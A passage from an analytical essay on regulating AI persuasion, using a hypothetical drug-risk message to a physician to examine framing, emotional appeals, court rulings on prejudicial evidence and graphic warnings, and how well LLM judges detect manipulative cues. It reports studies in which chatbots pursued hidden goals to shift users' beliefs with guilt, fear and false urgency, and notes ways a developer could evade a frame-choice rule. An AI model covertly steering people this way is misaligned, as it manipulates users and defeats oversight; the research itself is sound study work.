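So every message has a frame in the weak sense, but many have none in the stronger sense. The AI must choose some words for the death rate, but it doesn't have to call the new drug a scandal. A model can also change the tone of its material without having a persuasive goal. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found that summaries by older and mostly small models changed the tone of the source in about 22% of cases, most often to or from neutral.

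### What a listener can learn from a frame

The argument so far has treated a physician who reacts to wording as making a mistake, which is sometimes unfair. Two frames are logically equivalent if each is true exactly when the other is. They are also information equivalent if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker picked. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that rationality requires equal responses to logically equivalent frames only when they are also information equivalent.

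The chapter *Framing Effects and Rationality* describes an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and reported the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, while others had a die with five black sides and one white one. When black came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported the result in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Speakers tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would have expected.

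A listener can draw an inference from this habit. If speakers are more likely to use frame A when a background fact C is true than when it is false, hearing A rather than B should raise the listener's probability for C. Suppose a listener knows that black came up three times and thinks the two dice equally likely. If the speaker describes the result in terms of black, the listener's probability that the die has only one black side should rise from 50% to 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%.

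People do seem to draw such inferences. Sher and McKenzie gave participants a full glass and an empty glass, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then hand over a "half-empty" or a "half-full" glass. Participants were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. In other studies the chapter describes, speakers were more likely to quote a treatment's mortality rate when it was above the reference point, and listeners could infer the reference point from that choice.

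In the drug example, the natural reference point is the old drug's four deaths a year. A physician who takes "five will die" as a hint that the death rate is unusually high would be right, whereas "99.95% survive" might wrongly suggest that survival is better than usual. The more alarming wording may therefore leave the physician better informed. But the hint is weak. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) describes speakers' tendencies to mention the component that has grown and the component that is larger. More patients die on the new drug, but a speaker might still say "99.95% survive" simply because survivors far outnumber deaths.

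A frame can also reveal what the speaker prefers. Sher and McKenzie showed people the disease problem with the numbers of lives saved and lost both stated, asked which programme they preferred, and then had them describe the options to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener could reasonably treat "200 will be saved" as a mild recommendation. Sher and McKenzie regard this work as preliminary and leave open whether such hints explain the original reversal.

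McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) report in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that participants often find it reasonable to respond differently to different frames, and that arguments on both sides barely change their minds.

This research blurs the boundary between rational and non-rational persuasion because wording, which looks like a non-rational influence, can be evidence, and a response to it is then partly a response to reasons. But wording is evidence only while the speaker's choice of frame varies with the facts. If the AI writes "five will die" to sceptical physicians and "99.95% survive" to everyone else, its wording depends on how sceptical it judges the physician to be, so it provides no evidence about the drug. The physician can't tell this from the message and may still treat the wording as evidence.

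### Four rules for choosing a frame

A regulator could allow framing but limit how the AI chooses frames. The table applies four possible rules to messages B and F.

| Rule | Effect on message B | Effect on message F |
|---|---|---|
| State both frames | It becomes "9,995 of 10,000 will survive and five will die" | It gains the new drug's survivors but still omits the old drug |
| Fix or randomise the order | Survivors or deaths come first by rule or by chance | None, because there is only one figure |
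| Use absolute numbers | "Five in 10,000 will die" replaces a bare "five" or a percentage | It gains a denominator but still omits the old drug |
| Ignore the predicted effect | The AI may not pick "five will die" because it will alarm this physician | The AI may not omit the old drug for its effect, but only if the rule covers the selection of facts |

Stating both frames has the best experimental support. When Zhang and colleagues included both probabilities in the prompt, the share of recommendations that changed with the framing fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, close to the 7.1% that changed when the models received an identical prompt twice. Instructing the models to look past the framing reduced the share only to 22.8%. The test covered three language models and 32 scenarios, so its results are only suggestive about physicians. An inspector can check whether a message states both frames by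 reading it, without knowing the AI's aims.

One of the two frames still has to come first. A fixed order is simple to audit, but if people give extra weight to whatever they read first, it tilts every message the same way. A random order cancels the tilt across many messages, although each physician still sees only one order. An auditor can check for randomness statistically. In 1,000 messages, a fair coin would put deaths first between 469 and 531 times about 95% of the time, so a system that did so 600 times would stand out. The auditor would also have to compare sceptical physicians with trusting ones, because a system could lead with deaths for the sceptics and still have an even split overall. Randomising also removes any information that the choice of frame would have conveyed. If the people with the dice had tossed a coin to decide which colour to mention, their listeners would have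 learned nothing from the choice.

The case for absolute numbers rests on the difference between relative and absolute risk. If a drug reduces a risk from 8 in 100 to 4 in 100, the relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is four percentage points. A physician quoted in I.M. Matters (2008), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reports that patients are more likely to take a medicine, and doctors to prescribe it, when they see the relative figure. If a new drug raises the death rate from 4 to 5 per 10,000 patients, an AI could truthfully write that it raises the death rate by 25%, or that it causes one extra death per 10,000 patients.

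The rule needs to specify a denominator and a period, since "one extra death a year" and "ten extra deaths over a decade" are both absolute figures. Specifying a denominator would even improve message A, because five and four deaths per 10,000 are easier to compare than 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2,500. Macchi and Zulato's results suggest that the rule should also require figures for successive periods not to overlap.

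The fourth rule turns the lesson of the subway car into a condition that an evaluator can test. Let x be the facts that the AI will report, f a frame for them, and d the predicted shift in this listener's belief under each available frame. The rule is:

P(f | x, d) = P(f | x) for every f, x and d.

Under this rule, if the facts stay the same, a change in the predicted effects must not change the probability that the AI uses a given frame. An evaluator could keep the death rates the same, tell the AI in one run that the physician responds strongly to deaths and in another that the physician responds to survival rates, and compare the wording. The rule would still let the AI report deaths to everyone, or report them whenever the new treatment's death rate is higher than the old one's. The second policy would keep the wording informative in the way Sher and McKenzie describe.

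A developer could satisfy this condition and still exploit framing. It might test both wordings on thousands of physicians, find that the one mentioning deaths alarms them more, and make it the default for everyone. The AI's choice of wording would then not depend on d, because the developer had already chosen based on average effects. Training that rewards agreement can produce the same default without anyone predicting its effect. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover the developer's choice of defaults and the training process as well as the AI's behaviour in a conversation.

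Taken literally, the condition also forbids some helpful adaptation. Macchi and Zulato gave another 430 people the mortality figures in different formats. When the figures were overlapping totals, 52% thought they were wrong and 17% chose surgery. When they were in the "22 more, 34 more" format, 11% thought they were wrong and 69% chose surgery. An AI that picks the second format because people understand it better will also know that it changes their choice.

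The rule could allow the AI to consider whether a listener will understand a message, as long as it ignores which option the listener will then favour. Evaluators can check understanding separately, for instance by asking listeners how many patients die in total. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) make a similar distinction about nudges, and recommend helping people reason well instead of steering them towards particular outcomes.

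### Choosing the facts

Message F shows the limits of rules about presentation, because the AI can add the survivors and a denominator and still leave out the four deaths on the old drug. The fourth rule as written doesn't cover this omission either, since x contains only the facts that the AI has decided to report. A drafter could redefine x as everything relevant that the AI knows, and let f stand for a selection from it. The AI would then break the rule if it omitted the four deaths to stop the physician from dismissing a difference of one. But it would comply if it omitted them because the physician had asked only about the new drug, even though the physician would be just as badly informed.

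The AI in the example can give both wordings of a death rate, but no set of facts is complete in the same way. It might mention that the difference is smaller than the chance variation from one year to the next, that the drugs have other side effects, that one costs more, or that most of the patients who died were already very ill. Each of these could be true and could move the physician one way or the other. Including everything would not be neutral either, because the two death rates might get lost in a long report, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots were more persuasive when they made more claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about nudges that only provide information. For example, a nutrition label may lead shoppers to choose food for their health when they would otherwise have chosen it for its taste.

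A rule that requires the AI to include whatever is relevant still makes it think about effects on belief, because a fact is relevant to a decision if it ought to affect what a reasonable person concludes. The rule can require the AI to consider a reasonable listener and ignore the peculiarities of the actual one, but experts may disagree about what a reasonable listener needs. For example, they may disagree about whether to mention that the hospital would need about 36 years of records on each drug to see the difference reliably. One expert might call this fact essential because it explains why the physician hasn't noticed the extra deaths. Another might leave it out because it could lead the physician to dismiss a real danger.

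A narrower rule would fix message F. Whenever the AI gives a rate as a reason for or against one option, it would have to give the corresponding rate for the alternative. This works well when there are two drugs. If there is a third drug, or if some patients could do without treatment, someone has to decide which comparisons to require.

For recurring decisions, a hospital or regulator can list in advance the facts a message must include, such as the deaths, serious side effects and number of patients studied for each available treatment. An auditor with the same data could then check a message for omissions. The people writing the list would favour the considerations they thought important, but they would choose them in public and before they knew which drug the figures would support. When a physician asks a question that nobody anticipated, the AI has no list and must decide for itself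 which facts to include.

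## When is an emotional appeal accurate and relevant?

An AI might include what happened to a particular patient in a warning. Messages C and D both tell the true story of someone who died on the new drug, and both persuade largely through what the physician feels. A ban on every appeal to emotion would stop them, but it would also stop a warning that frightens people about a real danger. Some documents therefore allow such appeals. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, tells its models to use them only when they are "accurate and relevant", and EU guidelines also accept some. But it is not obvious what could make an emotion accurate.

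### Emotions that fit their objects

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle defines fear as a pain or disturbance from imagining a destructive or painful future evil, and pity as pain at an evil that has struck someone who did not deserve it. Under these definitions, each emotion has grounds that can be false. A passenger who panics at ordinary turbulence is wrong about the danger, and a donor who pities a swindler with a fake illness is wrong about the suffering. Philosophers say that an emotion fits its object when the object has the feature the emotion responds to, so fear fits danger and guilt fits wrongdoing by the person who feels it.

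Early in the same work, Aristotle also says that moving jurors to anger, envy or pity is like bending a ruler before measuring with it. He is criticising speakers who stir up feelings that have nothing to do with the facts in dispute, so his objection may be only to irrelevant emotion.

Noggle's modern account of manipulation is similar to this view, since he also holds that emotions should suit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on accounts of this kind, a guilt trip is objectionable because the guilt is inappropriate or excessive. For example, if Tonya plans to do something seriously immoral, Irving may not be manipulating her when he makes her feel guilty about it. Noggle also has an ideal for attention, which people fall short of when they focus on something less relevant to their choice.

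Noggle judges emotions by the influencer's ideals, which an inspector can't easily discover in an AI. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, ask whether the influenced person's state of mind is objectively faulty, and a test that outsiders can apply has to use this standard. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that persuaders should not appeal to emotions they do not share. This rule is simpler to state, but it would bar an AI without emotions from appealing to any emotion.

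An emotional appeal can go wrong in three places. The event that arouses the emotion may never have happened. The emotion may respond to something that has no bearing on the choice, as when a car salesman mentions his sick child. Or the emotion may be much stronger or weaker than the situation calls for. An acceptable appeal therefore has to meet three conditions:

1. The facts that arouse the emotion are true.
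2. The emotion bears on the decision, because it responds to something that is a reason for or against one of the options.
3. The strength of the emotion is in proportion to the stakes.

### Messages C and D

Message C meets the first condition because its story is true. An auditor with access to the hospital's records could confirm that the patient existed, took the new drug and died. Confirming that the drug caused the death is harder, because some very ill patients die whatever drug they take, but that is an ordinary medical question that the auditor can take to a specialist.

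The second condition can be read loosely or strictly. The story in message C makes the physician fear deaths from the new drug, and deaths are a good reason to avoid a drug. But both drugs kill people, and a story about a patient who died on the old one would be just as sad. On the loose reading, message C passes because it concerns a kind of harm that matters to the choice. On the strict reading, the emotion must respond to a difference between the options, so message C fails unless the AI adds that the old drug kills fewer people. Once the drafters choose a reading, reviewers should usually agree on which messages pass, and they would reject the salesman's appeal to his sick child on either reading.

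The third condition is the difficult one. The new drug causes one extra death for every 10,000 patients. A physician who treats 50 of these patients a year would expect to cause one extra death every 200 years by prescribing it, which seems to call for mild concern. Across the whole hospital, someone dies every year who would otherwise have lived, and that person's death is as bad as any other. Both descriptions are correct, but they suggest different amounts of feeling. There is no unit for measuring the physician's fear and no agreed way to decide how much fear a given number of deaths warrants.

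Message D contains the same story as message C, so the two have the same result on the first condition and usually on the second. Vivid details can add information, such as that the patient died slowly and in pain, but the physician's exhaustion adds none. If exhaustion makes the story affect the physician more than it would on a quiet morning, at least one of the two reactions is out of proportion, because the stakes are the same both times. The comparison doesn't show which one, or how strong the reaction should be, because a rested physician may feel too little.

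### One child or three million

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) made this comparison with charitable gifts in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to complete a survey, then let them donate some of it to the charity Save the Children. Some participants read statistics about hunger in Africa, including that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Others saw a photograph and a short description of one hungry girl, Rokia. In the first study, half of the participants also read a brief explanation beforehand that people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. In the third, one group received both Rokia's story and the statistics.

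| Average gift out of $5 | Statistics only | The girl's story only | Story with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, no lesson | $1.17 | $2.83 | Not tested |
| First study, after the lesson | $1.26 | $1.36 | Not tested |
| Third study | $1.14 | $2.38 | $1.43 |

One girl's story raised more than twice as much as statistics about millions of people. First teaching participants that people give more to individuals than to statistical victims cut gifts to the girl by half and had no significant effect on gifts in response to the statistics. In a second study, it made no difference whether the lesson described people as giving more to individuals or less to statistical victims, so participants were probably not just taking it as a hint that they gave individuals too much.

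Small and colleagues hold that there is no correct amount to give to a person in need, so they reject the conclusion that the story made people give too much. They say only that people care inconsistently, and that the inconsistency doesn't show whether the larger gift or the smaller one is the mistake. The third condition of the test for emotional appeals has the same gap.

The comparison is also flawed because, according to Slovic (2007) in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, the researchers earmarked donations for Rokia in the two conditions that included her story, but not in the condition with statistics alone. Some donors may have preferred to know where their money would go, which is a reason and not merely a feeling. Others may have thought that a few dollars would make no visible difference to a famine. To address this second possibility, Small and colleagues ran a fourth study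 in which participants either solved arithmetic problems or described their feelings before deciding how much to give. Those who did arithmetic gave less to Rokia, while donations in response to the statistics did not differ significantly.

Later work casts doubt on the size of the effect and perhaps on its existence. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that Maier and colleagues repeated and extended the research in 2024 and found no support for the effect. Whether the victim was identifiable explained almost none of the variation in their results. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley, covering 41 effects, had already found an average correlation of only 0.05. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many.

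The newest experiment falls between these results. In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) showed each of 460 people one of three videos about hunger and displacement in Somalia, then let them donate any part of a $2 bonus. People gave an average of $1.02 after the video of personal stories, $0.86 after the video of charts and figures, and $0.75 after the video that was half of each. Only the difference between the stories and the mixture was statistically significant.

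So the evidence that a true story moves people disproportionately is weaker than the first table suggests, at least for charity appeals that researchers wrote for a general audience. An appeal by a skilled writer may do better than the average leaflet. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that donation appeals written by language models outperformed those written by people, with no sign that the advantage depended on how personalised the appeals were. None of these experiments tested physicians choosing a drug.

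### The numbing effect of statistics

A defender of message C could argue that the physician's reaction to plain figures is the faulty one. Slovic maintains that people don't grasp what large numbers of deaths mean, because they need some feeling about a fact before they will use it in a decision. On this view, a physician who reads "1 in 2,000" and feels nothing has not fully understood the warning, and the story of one patient corrects this.

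Slovic borrows a model from research on the senses. The felt size of a stimulus, ψ, often grows as a power of its real size, Φ:

ψ = Φ^β, with β below 1.

Some studies of brightness give β a value of about 0.5, so that a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Suppose a physician's concern about deaths followed the same curve. Five deaths would then feel √5/√4, or about 1.12, times as bad as four, so a 25% rise in deaths would raise the physician's concern by only about 12%. Nobody has measured the exponent for physicians, so this is only an illustration of how message A could leave a reader less worried than the facts warrant.

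The way a writer expresses a number can also change its emotional effect. In an experiment that Slovic describes, students who read that new airport safety equipment would save 98% of 150 lives at risk supported it more strongly than students who read that it would save 150 lives. Even those who read that it would save 85% of the 150 supported it more strongly than those who read that it would save 150. People probably find it hard to judge whether 150 is a lot, whereas 98% is obviously close to the maximum.

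These findings undermine the assumption that a message without a story is neutral, but they don't show that a story produces the right amount of concern. If stories corrected for numbing, adding one to a set of statistics should raise donations. In Small and colleagues' third study, donations rose from $1.14 to $1.43, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Lee-Robbins and Adar's experiment, the video that mixed stories with statistics drew the smallest donations. Its viewers were not significantly less upset than viewers of the personal stories, so something other than numbed feelings may explain why they gave less.

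Slovic's argument also lacks a single standard for how strong an emotional reaction should be. He offers two models of how much people ought to value saving lives. In one, every life counts equally, so saving ten is ten times as valuable as saving one. In the other, large losses count for disproportionately more because they threaten the survival of a whole community. A reaction could be in proportion under the first model and too weak under the second. Slovic wants laws and institutions that commit governments to act against genocide even when the public feels little, rather than relying on better stories alone.

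Small and colleagues make a more practical case for stories. Money spent on one famous victim could often save more people elsewhere, but without such victims people might give less in total, so a distorted appeal may do more good than an accurate one. This reasoning applies poorly to the hospital, because a charity usually wants larger gifts, whereas a physician has to weigh competing considerations, and more fear does not always improve that judgment. If the new drug spared 500 patients a year from severe pain, a moving story about the one who died could lead the physician to undervalue that benefit.

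Whether a story is proportionate could be judged by its effect on the decision, without measuring emotion, but only where someone other than the AI knows what a careful decision would be. The story would be proportionate if the physician made the same choice after hearing it as after studying all the evidence at leisure. Researchers could apply this test in an experiment where they know what careful physicians decide. In the situation that motivates the ban, the overseer cannot study all the evidence, and the only available answer comes from the AI telling the story.

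### Unfair prejudice in court

American judges regularly decide whether true and relevant material is too inflammatory for a jury. Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets them exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove something in dispute. The drafting committee defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one. Evidence is not unfair merely because it damages the defendant. A fingerprint on a murder weapon is very damaging, but it persuades jurors by showing who held the weapon.

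The Supreme Court applied the rule in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). Prosecutors had charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with possessing a gun as a convicted felon, so they had to prove his earlier conviction, which was for an assault that caused serious injury. Old Chief feared that jurors would convict him because they thought him violent, so he offered to concede that he had committed a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. According to Harvard Wiki, he proposed wording for the judge to use in telling the jury this. The prosecutor refused and insisted on presenting the conviction itself. The Court ruled 5 to 4 in Old Chief's favour, according to the O'Connor Institute. The concession proved everything that the law required, so the name and nature of the crime added little except the risk of prejudice.

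The Court assessed an emotional appeal by comparing two ways of proving the same fact and noticing that one carried far less risk. It therefore did not have to decide how much alarm an old assault deserved. The same comparison counts against message C, because message A contains everything the physician needs to compare the drugs, and it counts even more heavily against message D.

But the Court also explained why this reasoning has limits. Prosecutors may normally choose how to prove their case, and a defendant can't reduce a crime to a list of bare admissions. "A syllogism is not a story," the Court observed, and jurors may need the story to appreciate the human significance of what happened. Old Chief could keep his conviction out because his legal status was separate from the events of the alleged crime. Slovic makes a similar argument about statistics. Whether two death rates can replace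 a patient's story depends on whether the physician grasps what the rates mean, and the experiments have not settled whether physicians do.

Photographs of victims raise the same problem more sharply. Bandes and Salerno (2015) examine gruesome photographs as copies of reality, as information, and as persuasion and manipulation, among other things. *White mock jurors' moral emotional responses to viewing female victim photographs* reports an experiment in which seeing pictures of a woman's body after her death made White participants more likely to convict when she was White or Latina, but not when she was Black. Because the victim's race has no bearing on whether the defendant is guilty, this inconsistency is evidence of a disproportionate response, even though the photographs were genuine. That conclusion doesn't depend on any view about how much anger is right.

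The word "substantially" in Rule 403 favours letting evidence in, and appeals courts generally overturn a trial judge's decision only if it was an abuse of discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar photographs, and both rulings can stand. In court, the opposing lawyer can object before the jurors see anything, a safeguard the hospital lacks because nobody is there to object when an AI writes to a physician.

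### The cigarette warnings

Three federal appeals courts have considered whether an image that provokes emotion can be purely factual. In 2009 Congress ordered the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates tobacco, to require colour pictures of the effects of smoking on cigarette packs. Such requirements compel companies to speak, which raises a question under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If the required message is "purely factual and uncontroversial", courts can apply the lenient test from the 1985 case *Zauderer*, under which the requirement mainly has to be reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome. Otherwise they may use the stricter *Central Hudson* test, under which the government must show that the requirement directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

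The FDA issued its first set of images in 2011. They included healthy and diseased lungs side by side, a dead body and a crying woman, and came with a phone number for people who wanted to quit. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit appeals court held that the images were not purely factual because they were "primarily intended to evoke an emotional response" and consumers might misinterpret them. The court applied *Central Hudson* and struck the rule down because it saw no evidence that the images would directly reduce the number of smokers.

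The FDA tried again in 2020 with eleven warnings, each pairing a picture with a statement about a health effect. The pictures included tumours on a woman's neck and a child using an oxygen mask (Texas Lawbook), and feet blackened by poor blood flow (McGill, 2024, *Requiring ugly images of smoking's harm on cigarettes won't breach First Amendment*). A trial judge in Texas rejected these warnings too, reasoning that pictures are open to too many interpretations. For example, a viewer might take the image about heart disease to mean that open-heart surgery is the usual treatment.

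The Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024). It held that the warnings were factual and uncontroversial, applied *Zauderer* and found no violation of the First Amendment. 600 Camp's *No, Big Tobacco* (2024) quotes the court's summary, which begins by saying that images can be factual. The Fifth Circuit also quotes a 2012 decision by the Sixth Circuit, which had upheld the 2009 law without ruling on any particular images. The Sixth Circuit said that facts can upset people and even overwhelm their reason without becoming opinions. The legal question was whether a warning conveyed a fact or an opinion, and its emotional effect did not decide that.

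In R.J. Reynolds' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024), the tobacco companies told the Supreme Court that the rulings of the D.C. and Fifth Circuits were in direct conflict, and called the old and new warnings "materially identical". That overstates the similarity, because the crying woman in the old warnings shows how someone feels, while the blackened foot in the new ones shows a symptom. The government had also changed its stated purpose from reducing smoking to improving public understanding of the risks, which is easier for a picture to achieve. The D.C. Circuit had read *Zauderer* as covering only warnings that correct a deception, a limit that its full bench abandoned in 2014. According to *5th Circuit allows image-based tobacco warnings in barest nod to consistency* (2024), the Fifth Circuit applied *Zauderer*'s lenient test to compelled commercial speech of every kind.

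Even allowing for these differences, the courts disagree. The D.C. Circuit treated the purpose of arousing emotion as a reason to doubt that an image was factual. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits asked what an image conveyed, which is close to checking the first condition of the three-part test. Neither approach establishes how much disgust or fear the risk of smoking deserves. Smokers also can't learn from a picture of a blackened foot how likely they are to lose a foot, just as the physician can't learn from the story in message C how many patients die.

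The Supreme Court declined to take the case, but the warnings still did not appear. According to Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026), the same appeals court decided in August 2026 that the FDA had probably exceeded its powers, because Congress had listed nine warnings and the agency had written eleven. A court in Georgia had meanwhile thrown out the rule because the FDA had failed to disclose important data, and the agency's appeal was still pending. Neither ruling concerned emotion, so the seventeen-year delay since Congress asked for the pictures is not evidence that courts cannot decide when an emotional image is acceptable.

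### Lines drawn one case at a time

These cases show that people can draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable emotional appeals, but slowly and with much disagreement. This kind of review suits a message that many people will see in the same form. Lawyers can argue for years about eleven images because each will appear on millions of packs. A hospital could similarly review one patient's story before its AI told it to every physician. But if the AI writes a new message for each physician, it has to predict the reviewers' verdict every time, and careful reviewers can differ widely, as the D.C. and Fifth Circuits did.

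Drafters could still use the parts of the test that need no scale. They could require every story to be true and to appear beside the death rates for both drugs, and they could forbid the AI to exploit a physician's tiredness or low mood. Message C would then be acceptable once the AI added the figures, but message D would still be forbidden. Requiring figures would weaken some true warnings if physicians behaved like the donors in Small and colleagues' third study, who gave less when statistics accompanied the girl's story.

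The drafters would still have to decide how vividly the AI may tell a true story to a physician who is rested and has seen the figures. Reviewers can compare versions to see whether the extra detail adds information, but they have no common measure of how strongly someone should feel about one death a year. Counting the fear and guilt cues in the message would not give them one, because an accurate warning may contain as many as a false alarm.

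## Can people and classifiers agree on which messages break the ban?

Counting manipulative cues, such as guilt appeals and false urgency, can't settle how much fear a true warning should cause, but it might catch cruder violations. A ban could list forbidden cues and leave software to look for them, since no hospital could pay people to read every message its AI sends. The software is usually an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label or score another model's output. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 10,101 participants that used an LLM judge and tested how well its labels matched people's.

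### Counting cues and measuring their effects

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, separately measured propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative cues, and efficacy, which is how much it changes beliefs or behaviour. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Some participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious supplements. Everyone gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. They could then act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

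About a third of the participants formed a control group and learned about the topic from cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative cues. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

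The judge checked for eight cues drawn from El-Sayed and colleagues' work: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, "othering" (setting an in-group against a blamed out-group), doubt about the people and institutions around the user, and doubt about the user's own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when the model was given only the goal. Both figures come from the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated the judge only on that subject.

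If the cues caused most of the persuasion, the model should have changed many more minds when it used them over three times as often. The table shows the share of participants who moved towards the favoured side, calculated from the study's counts and odds ratios. "Strengthened" means someone who began neutral or on that side moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. "Flipped" means someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint.

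| Domain and outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Public policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy, the model changed more minds than the cards did, both with and without the instruction to use cues, and the two conditions did not differ significantly. In finance, the instruction significantly increased the share of people whose preference grew stronger, but not the share who switched. In health, it increased both. Without it, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening a preference, perhaps because its safety guardrails on health made it dull. Participants did rate the health conversations as more repetitive and less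 engaging than the others. The two AI conditions never differed significantly in what people went on to do.

So the instruction mattered in three of the six comparisons of belief, but even in those three, the cues may not explain the difference. Nobody counted cues in the finance and health conversations. The two sets of instructions may also have differed in other ways, since Akbulut and colleagues mention an order not to deceive, but only for the model that was given just a goal.

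The results also varied by cue. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's side, while othering and doubt about the user's environment were associated with more. The researchers revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and they did not correct for the number of correlations tested. The direction of causation is also unclear. A model may appeal to fear and guilt when a listener is already resisting, which would make those appeals look ineffective even if they helped a little.

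*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between cues and effects. In the study, 1,035 people discussed everyday problems with a chatbot, which in some conditions had a hidden aim. The researchers then ran prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on the transcripts. The manipulation labels did not predict how far a person's belief moved. Only an overall rating of persuasiveness did, and the correlation was weak (0.137).

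These findings weaken the argument that cues should be banned because they make AI too persuasive. A drafter could reply that a guilt trip wrongs the listener whether or not it works. That is reasonable, but the ban would then depend entirely on whether the cue was present, and therefore on how the drafter defines the cue.

### When a justified warning counts as a cue

Akbulut and colleagues gave their judge a narrower definition of an appeal to fear than the name suggests. The message must cause "excessive negative emotions" by exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones. An accurate warning about the new drug would therefore not count, even if it frightened the physician. Similarly, a false promise counts only if the promised reward is highly unlikely to arrive.

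Most of the other definitions lack such an exemption. An appeal to guilt is anything that makes people feel they have acted wrongly or harmfully, including by doing nothing, whether or not they have. If the AI told the physician, "Each year you keep prescribing this drug, one more patient will die," the statement could count as a guilt appeal even though it is true of the hospital as a whole. The definition of false urgency covers pressure through a limited timeframe and doesn't require the deadline to be false. Doubt about the environment includes questioning the validity of information from institutions. Taken literally, this would cover an AI that correctly told the physician that the manufacturer's leaflet was out of date.

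Adding the missing exemptions would make the judge's task harder. To decide whether a message exaggerates a danger, the judge has to know how large the danger is, and the transcript may not contain that information. To decide whether the resulting fear is excessive, the judge also has to decide how much fear the danger warrants, and there is no agreed scale for that. Without the exemptions, though, the ban forbids some accurate criticism.

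### How well the judge performed

Akbulut and colleagues began with responses that plainly did or did not contain a given cue. For each cue, two to five outside experts labelled the responses. The experts were all university professors who study manipulation or related subjects. The judge's labels matched theirs 94.8% of the time. Its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 0.928, and its recall (the share of real cues it flagged) was 0.938.

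The researchers then built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, taking up to 100 per cue. This set had many borderline cases and no obviously innocent ones. Two people labelled each response using written definitions and examples. Against their labels, the updated judge's accuracy was 0.573 and its precision 0.699, so people disagreed with about 30% of its flags. If both figures pool the same responses, the judge must also have missed a cue that people saw in at least 18% of the set.

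Finally, experts labelled a small number of the hard cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, agreement was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's labels reflect a more stable, though conservative, idea of the cues than laypeople's labels do.

That reading relies heavily on a small sample. A score of 0.15 is not far above chance, and the difference between the two scores could easily be noise. The test also deliberately left out the obvious cases, on which everyone would have agreed, so the scores are a poor guide to agreement on ordinary messages. But disputes about enforcement will mostly concern hard cases like these, and a regulator who fined a developer over one could not count on a second reviewer to agree.

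### How many flags would be correct

Even a judge that does well on clear examples can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. The published figures don't include the judge's false-alarm rate, the share of innocent messages that it flags, but they are enough to estimate it.

Let π be the share of clear examples that contained a cue. Correct flags make up 0.938π of the set, and missed cues make up 0.062π. Because 92.8% of flags were correct, false alarms make up 0.938π × 0.072/0.928, or about 0.073π. Accuracy was 94.8%, so missed cues and false alarms together make up 5.2% of the set. This makes π about 0.39 and puts false alarms at about 2.8% of the set. About 61% of the examples had no cue, so the false-alarm rate is 2.8/61, or about 4.6%.

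If b is the true share of violations among the messages an AI sends, the share of flags that are correct is:

0.938b / (0.938b + 0.046(1 − b))

| True share of violations | Correct flags per 10,000 messages | False alarms per 10,000 messages | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94 | 455 | 17% |
| 4.7% | 441 | 438 | 50% |
| 8.8% | 825 | 420 | 66% |

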